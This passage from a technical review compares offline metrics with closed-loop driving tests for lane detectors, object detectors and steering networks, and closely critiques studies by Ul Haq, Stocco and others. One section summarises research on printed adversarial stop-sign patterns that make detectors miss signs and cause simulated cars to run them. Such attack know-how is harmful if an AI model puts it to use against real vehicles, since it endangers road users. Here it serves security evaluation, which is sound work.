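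The changes that did matter often made the decision worse, as they did on 40% of the 273 frames. On one of these frames, the low-resolution detector missed a bus outside the car's path, and the controller correctly maintained speed. The high-resolution detector found the bus, but the software wrongly placed it in the car's path, and the controller braked hard. When Cong and Luong did not supply the objects' true positions, 34% to 62% of the changes that mattered made the decision worse, depending on the setting.

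These figures describe single decisions. Cong and Luong also let one planner keep driving for eight seconds in 70 cases where the change in detections affected the safety of the drive. In 57% of these cases, the change affected the drive in the same direction as the single decision, but the margin of error includes 50%, the rate expected by chance. It is therefore unclear whether even a single-frame score based on decisions predicts how well a planner drives.

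### Lane detectors

Researchers usually judge lane detectors by two scores from a 2017 competition run by the company TuSimple. Accuracy is the share of sampled points along a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the annotation. The F1 score is based on whole lines, and a line counts as found if more than 85% of its points are accurate. Sato and Chen doubted that these scores measure much that matters for driving. The 20-pixel limit has no particular justification, and the scores give equal weight to points near the car and far ahead, and to errors on the car's own lane lines and on those of neighbouring lanes. A lane-centring system steers towards the midpoint between the left and right lines, so if the detector places both too far out by the same distance, the errors cancel and the car stays in the centre.

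To measure driving directly, Sato and Chen defined the end-to-end lateral deviation as the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during a simulated drive. They calculated it from recorded video, warping each frame to match the car's new position, as Bojarski and colleagues had done. Each drive lasted 20 frames, or one second, and the controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, steered towards the midpoint of the detected lines.

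A surrogate metric takes less computation and needs the detector's output for only one frame. The simulated car takes one step based on that output and then follows the true lane centre for several more steps. The score is the largest deviation along the way, divided by the number of steps.

Sato and Chen tested four pretrained detectors, one for each main design. They measured accuracy and deviation on Comma2k19-LD, a dataset they built for the purpose. It holds 100 one-second clips recorded at more than 48 km/h, with lane lines marked by hand on all 2,000 frames. They ran each clip twice, once unchanged and once with the road surface altered to mislead the detector.

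| Detector | How it represents a line | Accuracy, ordinary road | Deviation, ordinary road | Accuracy, manipulated road | Deviation, manipulated road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Labels every pixel | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | Picks one point per image row | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | Fits a curve | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | Adjusts preset straight lines | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.72 m |

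PolyLaneNet had clearly the lowest accuracy on an ordinary road, but it kept the car as close to the centre as the other networks did. On manipulated roads it did best, although its accuracy was second lowest. Its lines were often displaced but stayed roughly parallel to the real ones, whereas SCNN's lines bent.

Sato and Chen's headline conclusion, that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse, rests on a misread correlation. For each detector, they correlated the conventional accuracy scores with the car's deviation from the centre across the 100 ordinary clips and got values between −0.55 and −0.65. The deviation is in metres, and smaller is better, so a negative correlation means that the car stayed closer to the centre on the clips where the detector was more accurate. (The surrogate, also in metres, correlates positively with the deviation, so Sato and Chen do not seem to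 have reversed the sign.) On ordinary roads, the accuracy correlations average 0.60 in size and the surrogate's average 0.59, so the surrogate predicted deviation no better than the conventional scores did.

Another experiment in the same study is consistent with this interpretation. After extra training on other clips from the same source, PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 and its deviation fell from 0.20 m to 0.13 m. LaneATT also improved on both measures.

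The comparison between detectors still holds, as does the result for manipulated roads. On those roads, accuracy was almost useless, with correlations between −0.27 and 0.08, while the surrogate's correlations were 0.93 or higher. All these results come from one-second drives, which give steering errors little time to build up or be corrected.

*LSM* (2024), a later paper that proposes a safety score for lane detectors, is more moderate. It reports that accuracy and safety go together in most scenarios but that some scenarios give misleading results. The conventional scores remain in use. *GFSR* (2026), for example, introduces a new detector and uses F1 as its main measure.

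### Object detectors

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran a larger closed-loop comparison in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight designs of laser-based object detector and saved a version of each after 36 and 72 hours of training. They then tested each of the 16 detectors in CARLA on 36 routes of about 1.5 km each, in dense traffic. The tracker, planner and controller stayed the same, and the simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights.

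The usual offline score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. The nuScenes Detection Score combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. Schreier and colleagues also tried two scores computed by running the planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measuring how far apart the two planned paths are. The table gives the size of each correlation across the 16 detectors.

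| Offline score | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the ends of planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

All of these correlations are high, and the offline scores took about four minutes to compute, while driving the routes took three days. The order within the table is less certain. With only 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes the others. Still, one would expect the planner-based scores to do best, since they leave out detection errors that don't affect the planner. They may not have done so because they count any change of path as an error, even from one safe path to another.

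With the sign in Sato and Chen's study corrected, both studies find that better offline scores go with better driving under ordinary conditions. Several differences could explain why the link is stronger in CARLA. Schreier and colleagues compared detectors by their averages over 36 routes, which evens out chance events, while Sato and Chen correlated single one-second clips for one detector at a time. The 16 detectors probably varied more in quality, because half of them had only half the training. Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline scores on data logged during the closed-loop drives themselves, which removes the distribution shift between the two tests, an advantage that a developer using someone else's recordings lacks.

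The planner also matters, and Schreier and colleagues used only one. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted three camera-based detectors to a new vehicle and passed the detections, before and after, to two planners that drove for 16 seconds at a time. For the first detector, mAP rose from 0.03 to 0.45. The success rate of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, rose from 71% to 80%. So the planner had completed most of its drives with a detector that was nearly useless by the conventional score. (Other cars in this simulation followed their recorded paths, and many of the drives may have needed little reaction to them.)

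Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, gained more from the same improvement, with its success rate rising from 48% to 61%. But when a different detector's mAP rose from 0.20 to 0.41, the planner's success rate barely changed, from 59.4% to 58.9%. Even with perfect information about the objects in view, it succeeded only 57% of the time, so the planner's own weaknesses were limiting it, not the detector.

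Some detection errors are harmless because of their direction. In an example from *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), two predicted boxes for a truck ahead overlap the true box equally well, and both are about 1.6 m out of place. One covers the side of the truck facing the car, so a car that brakes for the box also avoids the truck. The other leaves that side exposed, and the car may brake too late. Liao and colleagues built a score that rewards covering the side facing the car and compared it with collision rates in simulated drives with automatic emergency braking. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for the nuScenes Detection Score and 0.93 for the nuScenes Detection Score combined with the new score. The new score suits a car whose main task is to avoid collisions. A planner given boxes that were always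 too near would rarely collide but might brake for no reason.

### When a fooled detector doesn't fool the car

Security researchers have published designs for stop signs with printed patterns that make detectors miss them, and had judged these designs by the share of frames on which the detector failed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car using such a detector would run the sign. They filmed printed signs from the road, from 45 m to 4 m away, and found that four detectors missed them in 5% to 71% of frames, with an average of about 45%. They then applied the same miss rates to a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The car stopped every time at speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

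The tracker is much of the reason that missing an object on single frames does no harm. It keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row, which Wang and colleagues varied between 5 and 40. If a detector misses a sign on half of all frames at random, the chance of six misses in a row from a given frame is 1 in 64, and the chance of 40 is about one in a trillion. The misses were also concentrated at long range. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and one of the detectors still found the manipulated sign on 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m away. The timing of the failures mattered more than their average rate, as it did with steering errors.

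That protection has limits. Wang and colleagues made new designs that accounted for the vehicle's braking and tracking. The share of frames on which these fooled the detectors rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the car now ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs. For pedestrians, even an earlier published design that didn't account for the vehicle led to collisions in 47% of runs on average.

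## The study that compared both tests on the same scenarios

Small steering errors can carry a car out of its lane while large ones do no harm, and only measurement can show how often each happens. Ul Haq and colleagues ran both tests on three steering networks, using the same 90 simulated scenarios. The verdicts differed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the network. In almost all of these, the network passed the offline test but strayed too far from the lane centre in the closed-loop test. The study is the best-known evidence that offline tests are too lenient. But the cars failed the closed-loop test in most scenarios whatever the offline result, which weakens some of the study's conclusions.

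### The networks and the scenarios

Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda were all trained on the same 33,808 Udacity frames, but they process images differently. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and feeds it to a convolutional network, a standard design for recognising patterns in images. Chauffeur and Komanda combine a convolutional network with a recurrent one, which carries over information from earlier frames. Chauffeur uses the previous 100 frames, or five seconds of driving. Autumn and Chauffeur use cropped frames, while Komanda uses the whole image.

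Ul Haq and colleagues looked for more networks, but the other public ones were much less accurate or did not work with their simulator. The three they chose did not quite match their published accuracy. Chauffeur's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.092 on the Udacity test frames, compared with 0.058 on the competition's website. The team attributes the gap to differences in software versions.

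The 32 attributes that define a scenario in the PreScan simulator describe the road, vehicle, weather and surroundings. Constraints exclude unrealistic combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep curve. More than four billion combinations remain, so the team used pairwise coverage, a standard software testing technique, to select 90 scenarios. Every pair of attribute values, such as snow and a curved road, occurs together in at least one of them. This method is good at finding faults that two conditions cause together, but the scenarios are not a sample of ordinary driving. Rain and snow are common in these scenarios, whereas the Udacity test frames show only sunshine.

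For the offline test, the simulator calculated the correct steering angles from the path of the road and recorded the matching frames. The team computed each network's MAE on these frames. For the closed-loop test, they capped the largest lane offset at 1.5 m and divided it by 1.5, so that a value of 1 means the car has left its lane. The pass limits were an MAE of 0.1 (2.5°) and a normalised offset of 0.7 (about one metre).

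Both tests therefore used rendered images of the same roads in the same weather, which is a real strength of the design. Its weakness is that the offline frames come from a car that follows the road correctly. In the lane-keeping model, such frames reveal a network's bias but almost nothing about how it corrects an offset. (Stocco and colleagues later objected to these reference angles and to averaging the error over whole drives.)

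### Can simulated frames stand in for real ones?

The networks had learned from real video, so poor results in PreScan might only have reflected trouble with computer graphics. Ul Haq and colleagues checked for this first. They generated 100 random scenarios restricted to conditions found in the Udacity test video. For each one, they searched the video for a stretch of the same length whose steering differed by no more than 2.5° on average. They found matches for 92 scenarios and compared each network's MAE on the simulated frames with its MAE on the matching real ones.

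| Network | Average difference in MAE | Pairs that differ by no more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.027 | 95.6% |
| Komanda | 0.023 | 96.7% |
| Chauffeur | 0.080 | 66.3% |

The team concluded that simulated frames are a reliable alternative to real ones. That conclusion is generous, especially for Chauffeur, whose average difference is larger than its entire MAE on the real test frames (0.055). The tolerance of 0.1 is also as large as the pass limit, so a network with an MAE of 0.05 on real frames and 0.14 on simulated ones would count as consistent, although it passes only on the real frames. In every pair that exceeded the tolerance, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated frames. The team suggests that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images, while preprocessing protected Autumn.

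Stocco and colleagues re-analysed 31 of the 92 pairs and found that Autumn's errors on simulated and real frames had clearly different distributions in 30 of them. The check also left out the rain, snow and fog that appear in the main experiment. These problems don't invalidate the comparison between the two tests, because both used simulated frames. But they do mean that the networks were working in conditions they had not been trained for, which probably helps explain why they drove so badly.

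### The results

These are the counts for all three networks, with 90 scenarios each:

| Network and offline result | Closed-loop pass | Closed-loop fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autumn:** offline pass | 13 | 40 | 53 |
| **Autumn:** offline fail | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| **Chauffeur:** offline pass | 18 | 57 | 75 |
| **Chauffeur:** offline fail | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| **Komanda:** offline pass | 13 | 53 | 66 |
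| **Komanda:** offline fail | 1 | 23 | 24 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. Of the 152 disagreements, 150 were misses and two were false alarms.

In both false alarms, the network narrowly failed the offline test and narrowly passed the closed-loop test. Autumn had an MAE of 0.104 and a normalised offset of 0.667, and Komanda had 0.109 and 0.695. Ul Haq and colleagues examined these runs and found that the cars had stayed within the limit only because the road was short. The same could be true of some of the 44 agreed passes. The largest offset can rise but not fall as a run continues, while the average error has no tendency to rise, so longer roads would probably have produced more misses.

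They illustrate the misses with a scenario in which the network's error was below 1° on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. They attribute this to small errors accumulating. That is physically plausible, since a steady, uncorrected 1° bias takes a car that far in 2.6 seconds in the lane-keeping model. But the errors below 1° were measured on the offline frames. Once the car had drifted, the network received different frames, and the study did not measure its errors on those. The network may have made small errors throughout, or small errors at first and large ones once the car was off centre.

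The team also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between MAE and largest offset, which doesn't depend on the pass limits. It is 1 if the scenarios have the same order on both measures and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. For all three networks it was above 0 but below 0.5, so scenarios with larger offline errors tended to have larger offsets, but only loosely. The cap on the offset may have weakened the relationship, because a car that drifted 1.6 m and one that drove into a field both score 1. The team later describes the two measures as "not correlated", which is a stronger claim than their result supports.

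An earlier version of the study suggests that the number of misses depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested Autumn and Chauffeur on 50 random scenarios with the same limits. They found no false alarms, and the tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. The offline test caught 24 of Chauffeur's 41 closed-loop failures (59%). In the later version, it caught only 15 of 72 (21%), and Chauffeur had the most disagreement of any network. The network and the limits had not changed, so the drop in the catch rate presumably comes from the new scenarios or another change in the set-up.

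### What a pass or a failure was worth

A developer who runs the offline test first wants to know how much the result should change their expectations. The counts from the 90 scenarios give an answer:

| | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop failures that the offline test caught | 36 of 76 (47%) | 15 of 72 (21%) | 23 of 76 (30%) |
| Closed-loop failure rate, all scenarios | 84% | 80% | 84% |
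| Closed-loop failure rate after an offline pass | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Closed-loop failure rate after an offline failure | 97% | 100% | 96% |

A closed-loop failure was only slightly less likely after an offline pass, by nine percentage points for Autumn and by four for each of the others. In at least three out of four scenarios that a network passed offline, the car still failed to keep its lane in closed loop.

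Scenarios that failed the offline test failed in closed loop only somewhat more often than randomly chosen scenarios would have. The abstract states that large prediction errors "always" led to severe safety violations, which is correct apart from the two borderline cases. But the cars failed 83% of all runs, so almost any selection of scenarios would have contained mostly failures. Of the 37 Autumn scenarios that failed offline, 36 also failed in closed loop, compared with about 31 expected in a random selection of the same size. For Chauffeur, it was 15 out of 15, compared with an expected 12, and for Komanda, 23 out of 24, compared with about 20.

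The offline test did better than chance, but not by much. Random selection would do at least as well about once in 270 attempts for Autumn, once in 40 for Chauffeur and once in 16 for Komanda. The offline test also agreed with the simulator less often than a test that failed every scenario without running the network. Its agreement was 54% for Autumn, 37% for Chauffeur and 40% for Komanda, compared with 84%, 80% and 84% for failing every scenario.

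The high failure rate also left few opportunities for false alarms, which can occur only when the car stays within the limit. The car did so in 46 of the 270 runs, and the offline test failed two of those (4%). It failed 74 (33%) of the 224 runs in which the car strayed too far. These two rates suggest that the offline test can distinguish good runs from bad ones to some extent. If the rates stayed the same for a better network that failed only 10% of 1,000 scenarios, the offline test would catch about 33 of the 100 closed-loop failures and raise about 39 false alarms. More than half of the offline failures would be false alarms, compared with 3% in the study.

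The rates probably would not stay exactly the same, and two false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. But the example shows why the finding that a large offline error nearly always means a lane violation may not hold for networks that drive well. The finding about misses is more reliable because it rests on 224 failures, of which the offline test missed 150.

### The 2.5° limit

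The number of misses also depends on the offline limit, and there are two reasons to doubt that 2.5° was a good choice. The figures below are calculated from the lane-keeping model, not taken from the study.

Ul Haq and colleagues derived the limit from a fixed error in the car's *heading*, which at 30 km/h produces a drift of 0.98 m in 2.7 seconds. But the networks output a steering angle. The team took their scale for this angle from *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which defines it as the angle between the car's heading and its front wheels. As in the lane-keeping example, a steady front-wheel error of 2.5° would take the car about 4 m off course in the same time.

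A steady front-wheel error would have to stay within about 0.6°, or 0.024 on the dataset's scale, to keep the drift to one metre. All three networks would exceed that limit even on the real Udacity frames, where their MAEs were between 0.034 and 0.055. That limit would be too strict for most purposes, since real errors change direction and a network can steer back. Still, a limit four times as high will let more bad networks through. The assumed speed also makes the limit looser. The team chose 30 km/h because it was the slowest speed on normal roads in their scenarios, and at 60 km/h their heading calculation would give a limit of 1.3°.

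They also tried halving the limit to 0.05. They report that the counts changed, but that many disagreements remained and the offline test was still more lenient. They do not give the new counts, so it is hard to tell how many of the 150 misses depend on the limit. The scenario with errors below 1° would still be a miss, since its MAE was under 0.04.

The second problem is that the Udacity steering angle labels are numbers without a unit. Ul Haq and colleagues say in a footnote that they found no explicit explanation of what the numbers mean, so they followed Tian and colleagues, who say that a value of 1 stands for the car's maximum steering angle of 25°.

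Valiente, Zaman and colleagues (2019) interpret the same dataset's labels differently in *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles*, which proposes a network that also uses images from a car ahead. They treat the labels as the angle of the *steering wheel*, in radians. Their chart shows only labels between −1 and 1, which suggests that others lie outside this range and that 1 is therefore not the maximum.

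If the steering values are steering-wheel angles in radians, an error of 0.1 is 5.7° at the steering wheel. A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so the error at the front wheels would be about 0.4°, and holding it for 2.7 seconds would move the car about 0.6 m. The 0.1 limit would then be slightly too strict for a one-metre drift, rather than four times too loose.

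The unit could matter even more in the closed-loop test, where Ul Haq and colleagues had to convert the network's output into a steering input for the simulated car. If they multiplied the output by 25° and applied the result to the front wheels, but the networks had learned steering-wheel angles in radians, the car would have steered more than six times as sharply as intended. It could then have failed for reasons unrelated to the network's training. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The networks' errors on simulated frames were also mostly close to their errors on real ones, which is weak evidence that the simulator's reference angles were on the right scale. But angles near zero look much the same in any unit, so straight roads would not reveal a wrong conversion.

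### Looking for conditions in which the offline test is enough

Even if the offline test is unreliable overall, it might be reliable in some conditions. If it nearly always agreed with the simulator on straight roads, for example, developers could simulate only the curves. Ul Haq and colleagues searched for such conditions separately for each network, in three steps:

1. They labelled each of the 90 scenarios "agree" or "disagree" and used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to find the attributes that best predicted the label. It selected six attributes for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.
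2. They generated more scenarios to cover every combination of three values among the selected attributes, or every possible combination for Komanda. They then ran RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if-then rules from labelled examples.
3. They tested each rule on new scenarios that met its condition, and continued until the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was no wider than about ten percentage points either way.

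A rule's accuracy is the share of scenarios meeting its condition for which its prediction is correct. The third step was worthwhile, as the change in accuracy shows:

| Network | Condition | Prediction | Accuracy before step 3 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Dashed line at the kerb | Disagree | 58% | 61% |
| | Curved road | Disagree | 88% | 95% |
| | Anything else | Agree | 65% | 61% |
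| Chauffeur | Fog lights on | Agree | 59% | 58% |
| | Straight road with pavement as the ground surface | Agree | 90% | 71% |
| | Curved road | Agree | 70% | 55% |
| | Anything else | Disagree | 76% | 76% |
| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 76% | 59% |
| | Anything else | Disagree | 69% | 67% |

Every "agree" rule became less accurate with more data, as usually happens when an algorithm picks rules because they fit a small sample well. The most promising one fell from 90% to 71%, and none of the others ended higher. Three of the five have confidence intervals that include 50%. The team concluded that they could not identify conditions in which developers could rely on the offline test and skip the simulation.

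The rules also differ between networks. On curved roads, the tests almost always disagreed for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to Chauffeur's poor steering on curves, which shows up in both tests. They also note that Komanda is the only network whose rules involve buildings, and the only one that takes the whole image as input. These explanations make sense, but a developer would have to repeat the search, which takes hundreds of simulations, for every new network and perhaps after every retraining.

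In the 90 scenarios, Chauffeur had the fewest offline failures (15, against 24 for Komanda and 37 for Autumn) and the most disagreements between the two tests. These counts also do not fit their suggestion that Chauffeur has more "agree" rules because it performs poorly on simulated images and therefore fails both tests more often.

The search also looked for conditions that predict agreement, which includes both agreed passes and agreed failures, although the two are not equally useful to a developer. Offline failures were already dependable in this study, since 74 of the 76 also failed in simulation. The doubtful cases are the 194 offline passes, and a rule that predicts agreement 71% of the time may owe most of its accuracy to agreed failures. A more useful search would have looked only at offline passes and asked in which conditions the car then kept its lane, although the car did so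 in just 44 cases across the three networks, too few to learn much from.

Autumn's rule for curved roads is the most accurate, at 95%, and may be more useful than its label suggests. Nearly all disagreements in the study were misses. If that is also true on curves, an offline pass for Autumn on a curved road is a strong sign that the car will *fail* the closed-loop test.

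## The replication that found the two tests mostly agree

Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small model car, both in simulation and on a physical track. The offline and closed-loop verdicts agreed in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and the setting, compared with 37% to 54% of the 90 scenarios in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues.

Ul Haq and colleagues averaged prediction error over a whole drive by a reference driver, while Stocco and colleagues averaged it over the last three seconds before the car driven by the network left the road. A large error in those seconds helps explain a failure, but a developer can identify those seconds only after the car has failed.

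### Objections to the original comparison

The replication is based on the earlier, smaller version of the original study, but Stocco and colleagues argue that their objections also apply to the extended version.

Stocco and colleagues object first to the reference driver, the simulator's autopilot, which supplied the correct steering angles. The autopilot uses the exact shape of the road and stays in its lane. The network usually does not, so the two cars soon have different views of the road. They conclude that the autopilot's angles are a poor guide to what the network should have done, especially just before a failure.

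This objection doesn't quite fit the original design, in which the simulator recorded each frame together with its angle, so every angle was right for its frame. But the test lacked frames from near the edge of the lane, as does every offline test on somebody else's driving.

They also object to averaging over a whole drive, because it can hide a short burst of large errors. Suppose a network is off by 1° for 27 seconds and then by 10° for the three seconds before the car leaves its lane. Its MAE over the drive is 1.9°, which passes the 2.5° limit. Some of the original misses may have arisen this way, for instance when a network steered well on a straight and then badly on a bend. But averaging cannot explain all of them. In the scenario Ul Haq and colleagues use to illustrate a miss, the error was below 1° on every frame, so no stretch of that recording would have failed the test.

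Their third objection is that the original check on whether simulated frames can stand in for real ones paired drives by steering angle and ignored what the frames looked like. Stocco and colleagues recorded 31 drives on their own track and used CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one visual style to another, to make a simulated-looking copy of each of the 7,906 frames. On average, the networks' errors on the originals and the copies differed by 0.06 or less. But pairing frames that looked more alike did not always bring the errors closer together. For the Autumn network trained on real frames, only 39% of the drives stayed within the original tolerance of 0.1, compared with 74% under the original pairing.

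### The car, the track and the failures

Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, the kind of model car that Tampuu and colleagues used in their experiments on speed and delay. The track is a printed mat with a road 11 m long and 52 cm wide that has three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. A simulator reproduces both the car and the track.

A person drove the car at up to 1.4 m/s to produce the training data, once in simulation and once on the mat. The recordings deliberately included stretches where the car came close to the edge and recovered. The team trained Autumn and Chauffeur on each dataset, and all four resulting networks could drive around the track without leaving it. They have the same names as the networks in the original study but are different networks. For example, the replication's Chauffeur, as Stocco and colleagues describe it, has no recurrent part.

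To make the networks fail, the team altered the camera images during driving with 18 standard corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, changes in brightness and reduced resolution. Each network drove once with each corruption, and the car left the road in all 72 drives. Each network also drove one lap with clean images and stayed on the road. The team took 18 passing cases per network from that single lap.

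### Scoring the last three seconds

For each failed drive, the procedure was as follows:

1. Find the first frame on which the car is off the road. The simulator logs the car's position. On the physical track, a separate neural network estimates it from the camera image.
2. Take the 63 frames before that one, which cover three seconds at 21 frames per second. This is the pre-failure window.
3. For each frame in the window, find the training frame from the same part of the track that looks most like it. The measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the structure of two images and is less sensitive to other distortions.
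4. Use the human driver's angle on that training frame as the reference, and calculate the MAE over the window. The network fails the offline test if the MAE is 0.1 or more.

The matching in step 3 addresses the objection about the reference driver because it finds a steering angle for roughly the position the network's car was in. It works only because the training data include drives near the edge. It also introduces errors, because two frames that look alike can require different steering, for instance when the car's speed differs, and a person does not steer the same way every time. A poor match will usually increase the measured error, which in a pre-failure window makes the two tests look more likely to agree.

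The limit of 0.1 comes from the original study, where it stood for 2.5°. Stocco and colleagues repeat that figure, but they also write that an output of 1.0 on their car is about 16°, which makes 0.1 only 1.6°. The original study based its limit on the constant heading error that would carry a car too far sideways in 2.7 seconds. The same calculation would give about 3.9° for the model car at 1.4 m/s. The limit is therefore strict for this car, so its errors are more likely to be false alarms than misses.

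The team's technical report, *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving* (2023), illustrates what a window contains with one simulated drive in fog. Chauffeur's output is close to zero while the car is near the middle of the road, 0.62 when the car is a third of the way to the edge, and 0.85, close to full lock, when it is almost at the edge. The example does not include the reference angles, so the large outputs could be the mistake that took the car off the road or a late attempt to keep it on.

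### The results

There were 18 clean cases and 18 corrupted drives for each network:

| Setting and network | Agreed passes | False alarms | Agreed failures | Misses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Autumn | 18 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 94% |
| Simulation, Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Physical car, Autumn | 14 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 83% |
| Physical car, Chauffeur | 13 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 86% |

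For Chauffeur on the physical car, the published table lists 16 agreed failures and two misses, but its column totals imply 18 agreed failures and no misses. The text also reports no misses, with 86% agreement, so the last row above follows the text. If the two misses were real, the agreement would be 81%. Either way, the offline test missed few failures (four or six out of 72), whereas the original study's offline test missed 150 out of 224.

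### False alarms on the physical car

All nine false alarms came from the physical car. Stocco and colleagues looked closely at Autumn's four and give three examples.

In one, the human driver came out of a bend too fast and had to correct the car's path on the next straight. Autumn's output was near zero, which is normal for a straight road. In another, the human took a right-hand bend with the wheels at about 10°, while Autumn steered at nearly the full 16°. In the third, Autumn began to turn left a few frames before the human had. The car stayed on the road in all three cases.

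The team concludes that the networks had developed a driving style of their own, although they were trained to imitate a person. That fits the first and third examples well, where there was more than one safe way to steer. The second could equally be a real steering error that did not lead to a failure, because 6° is a large difference on a car that can only steer 16° either way. The team does not explain Chauffeur's five false alarms.

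### Averaging over the whole drive

Stocco and colleagues also scored the simulated drives with a method meant to copy the original study's. A person drove a lap to provide the reference angles, and the team averaged the error over the entire drive. There were still no false alarms, but many misses returned.

It is unclear how many failures the offline test missed. According to the published table, it missed 11 of 18 for Autumn and nine of 18 for Chauffeur, so the two tests disagreed in 31% and 25% of all cases. The text gives 50% and 22%, which would correspond to 18 misses for Autumn and eight for Chauffeur. The technical report contains the same conflict. Under either set of figures, the offline test missed at least eight of each network's 18 failures, compared with at most two when the team scored the window.

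This is good evidence that the way of measuring error can create or remove misses, because the drives were the same. The team changed both the stretch of driving they scored and the source of the reference angles, so the result does not show which change mattered. They could have separated the two by scoring the window against the human lap, or the whole drive against matched frames, but they report neither comparison.

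The frame counts suggest that the reference angles may have mattered more. The team counts 4,665 frames across the 72 failed drives, or about 65 per drive, and a window is 63 frames long. A full lap at 1.4 m/s would take about eight seconds, or 165 frames. If the count covers the complete drives, the cars typically left the road after about three seconds, so the window covered nearly the whole drive and averaging could have diluted very little. If it covers only the frames the team selected for scoring, dilution remains a possible explanation.

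### How both results can be right

The lane-keeping model shows how the same network can pass on a reference driver's frames and fail on the frames produced by its own driving. The following figures are calculated from the model, not taken from either study.

As before, the network that steers 1° too far left and never corrects for an offset passes the offline test on centred frames, but when it drives the car itself, the car is 1.5 m off centre after 2.6 seconds.

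The same network can also be scored on the frames from its own drive, against a reference driver who steers back by 2° for each metre of offset and 0.6° for each degree of heading. When the car is 1.5 m to the left, it is also pointing 8° to the left. The driver would steer 7.8° to the right, but the network still steers 1° to the left, an error of 8.8°. Over the 2.6 seconds the error averages 4.4°, and the network fails.

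Testing the network on frames from its own driving reveals the missing correction, which testing on centred frames could not. The visual matching used by Stocco and colleagues works like DAgger's expert but takes less labour, because it reuses steering angles from old recordings instead of having a person label each new frame.

### Explaining a failure and predicting one

Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline errors are highly correlated with real failures, and that investing in early testing can substantially reduce a company's risk of finding unexpected problems late. They add that companies should still not neglect field tests.

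Part of this is well supported. The replication shows that steering error is meaningful when the reference suits the car's actual position. Someone investigating a failed drive could use the method to find the frames where the steering went wrong, and perhaps to choose frames for retraining. The replication also weakens the original study's explanation that small errors accumulate unseen, because in most of these failures the errors were large by the time the car left the road.

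The advice about early testing needs more evidence than that, because a developer who tests offline first has recordings but no failed drive, and so no pre-failure window to score. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that finding the window precisely may be hard in most real settings, but the larger difficulty is that it does not exist until the car has driven. The window's frames also depend on the network's earlier outputs, so this is a closed-loop test with an offline score added. To show that offline testing predicts failures, the team needed to score each network on frames from independent drives and then see which networks or conditions failed.

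Every corrupted drive in the replication failed and every clean lap passed, so a program that only checked whether the image was corrupted would have agreed with the closed-loop test in all 144 cases. The high agreement between the offline and closed-loop tests could mean that large errors go with failures, or merely that corrupted images cause large errors. Corrupted drives on which the car stayed on the road would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

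The sample is also smaller than it looks. Eighteen separate three-second windows would take 54 seconds of driving, far longer than one lap, so the 18 clean cases for each network must overlap or be much shorter than the pre-failure windows. Even if the corrupted drives count as independent, finding no misses in 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. All the drives were on one track, which the networks had trained on, and the reference angles came from the same training data.

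The results also don't show that the score would work as a warning system while the car is driving. Such a system would have to score every stretch of road, and most stretches do not end in a failure. On the physical car, nine of the 36 clean cases (25%) raised a false alarm. If ten out of 1,000 stretches preceded a failure, a system with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 250 false alarms.

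### Later work by the same group

The original team does not seem to have published a reply, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with pre-failure windows. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that research on the link between the two tests has rarely gone beyond simple settings.

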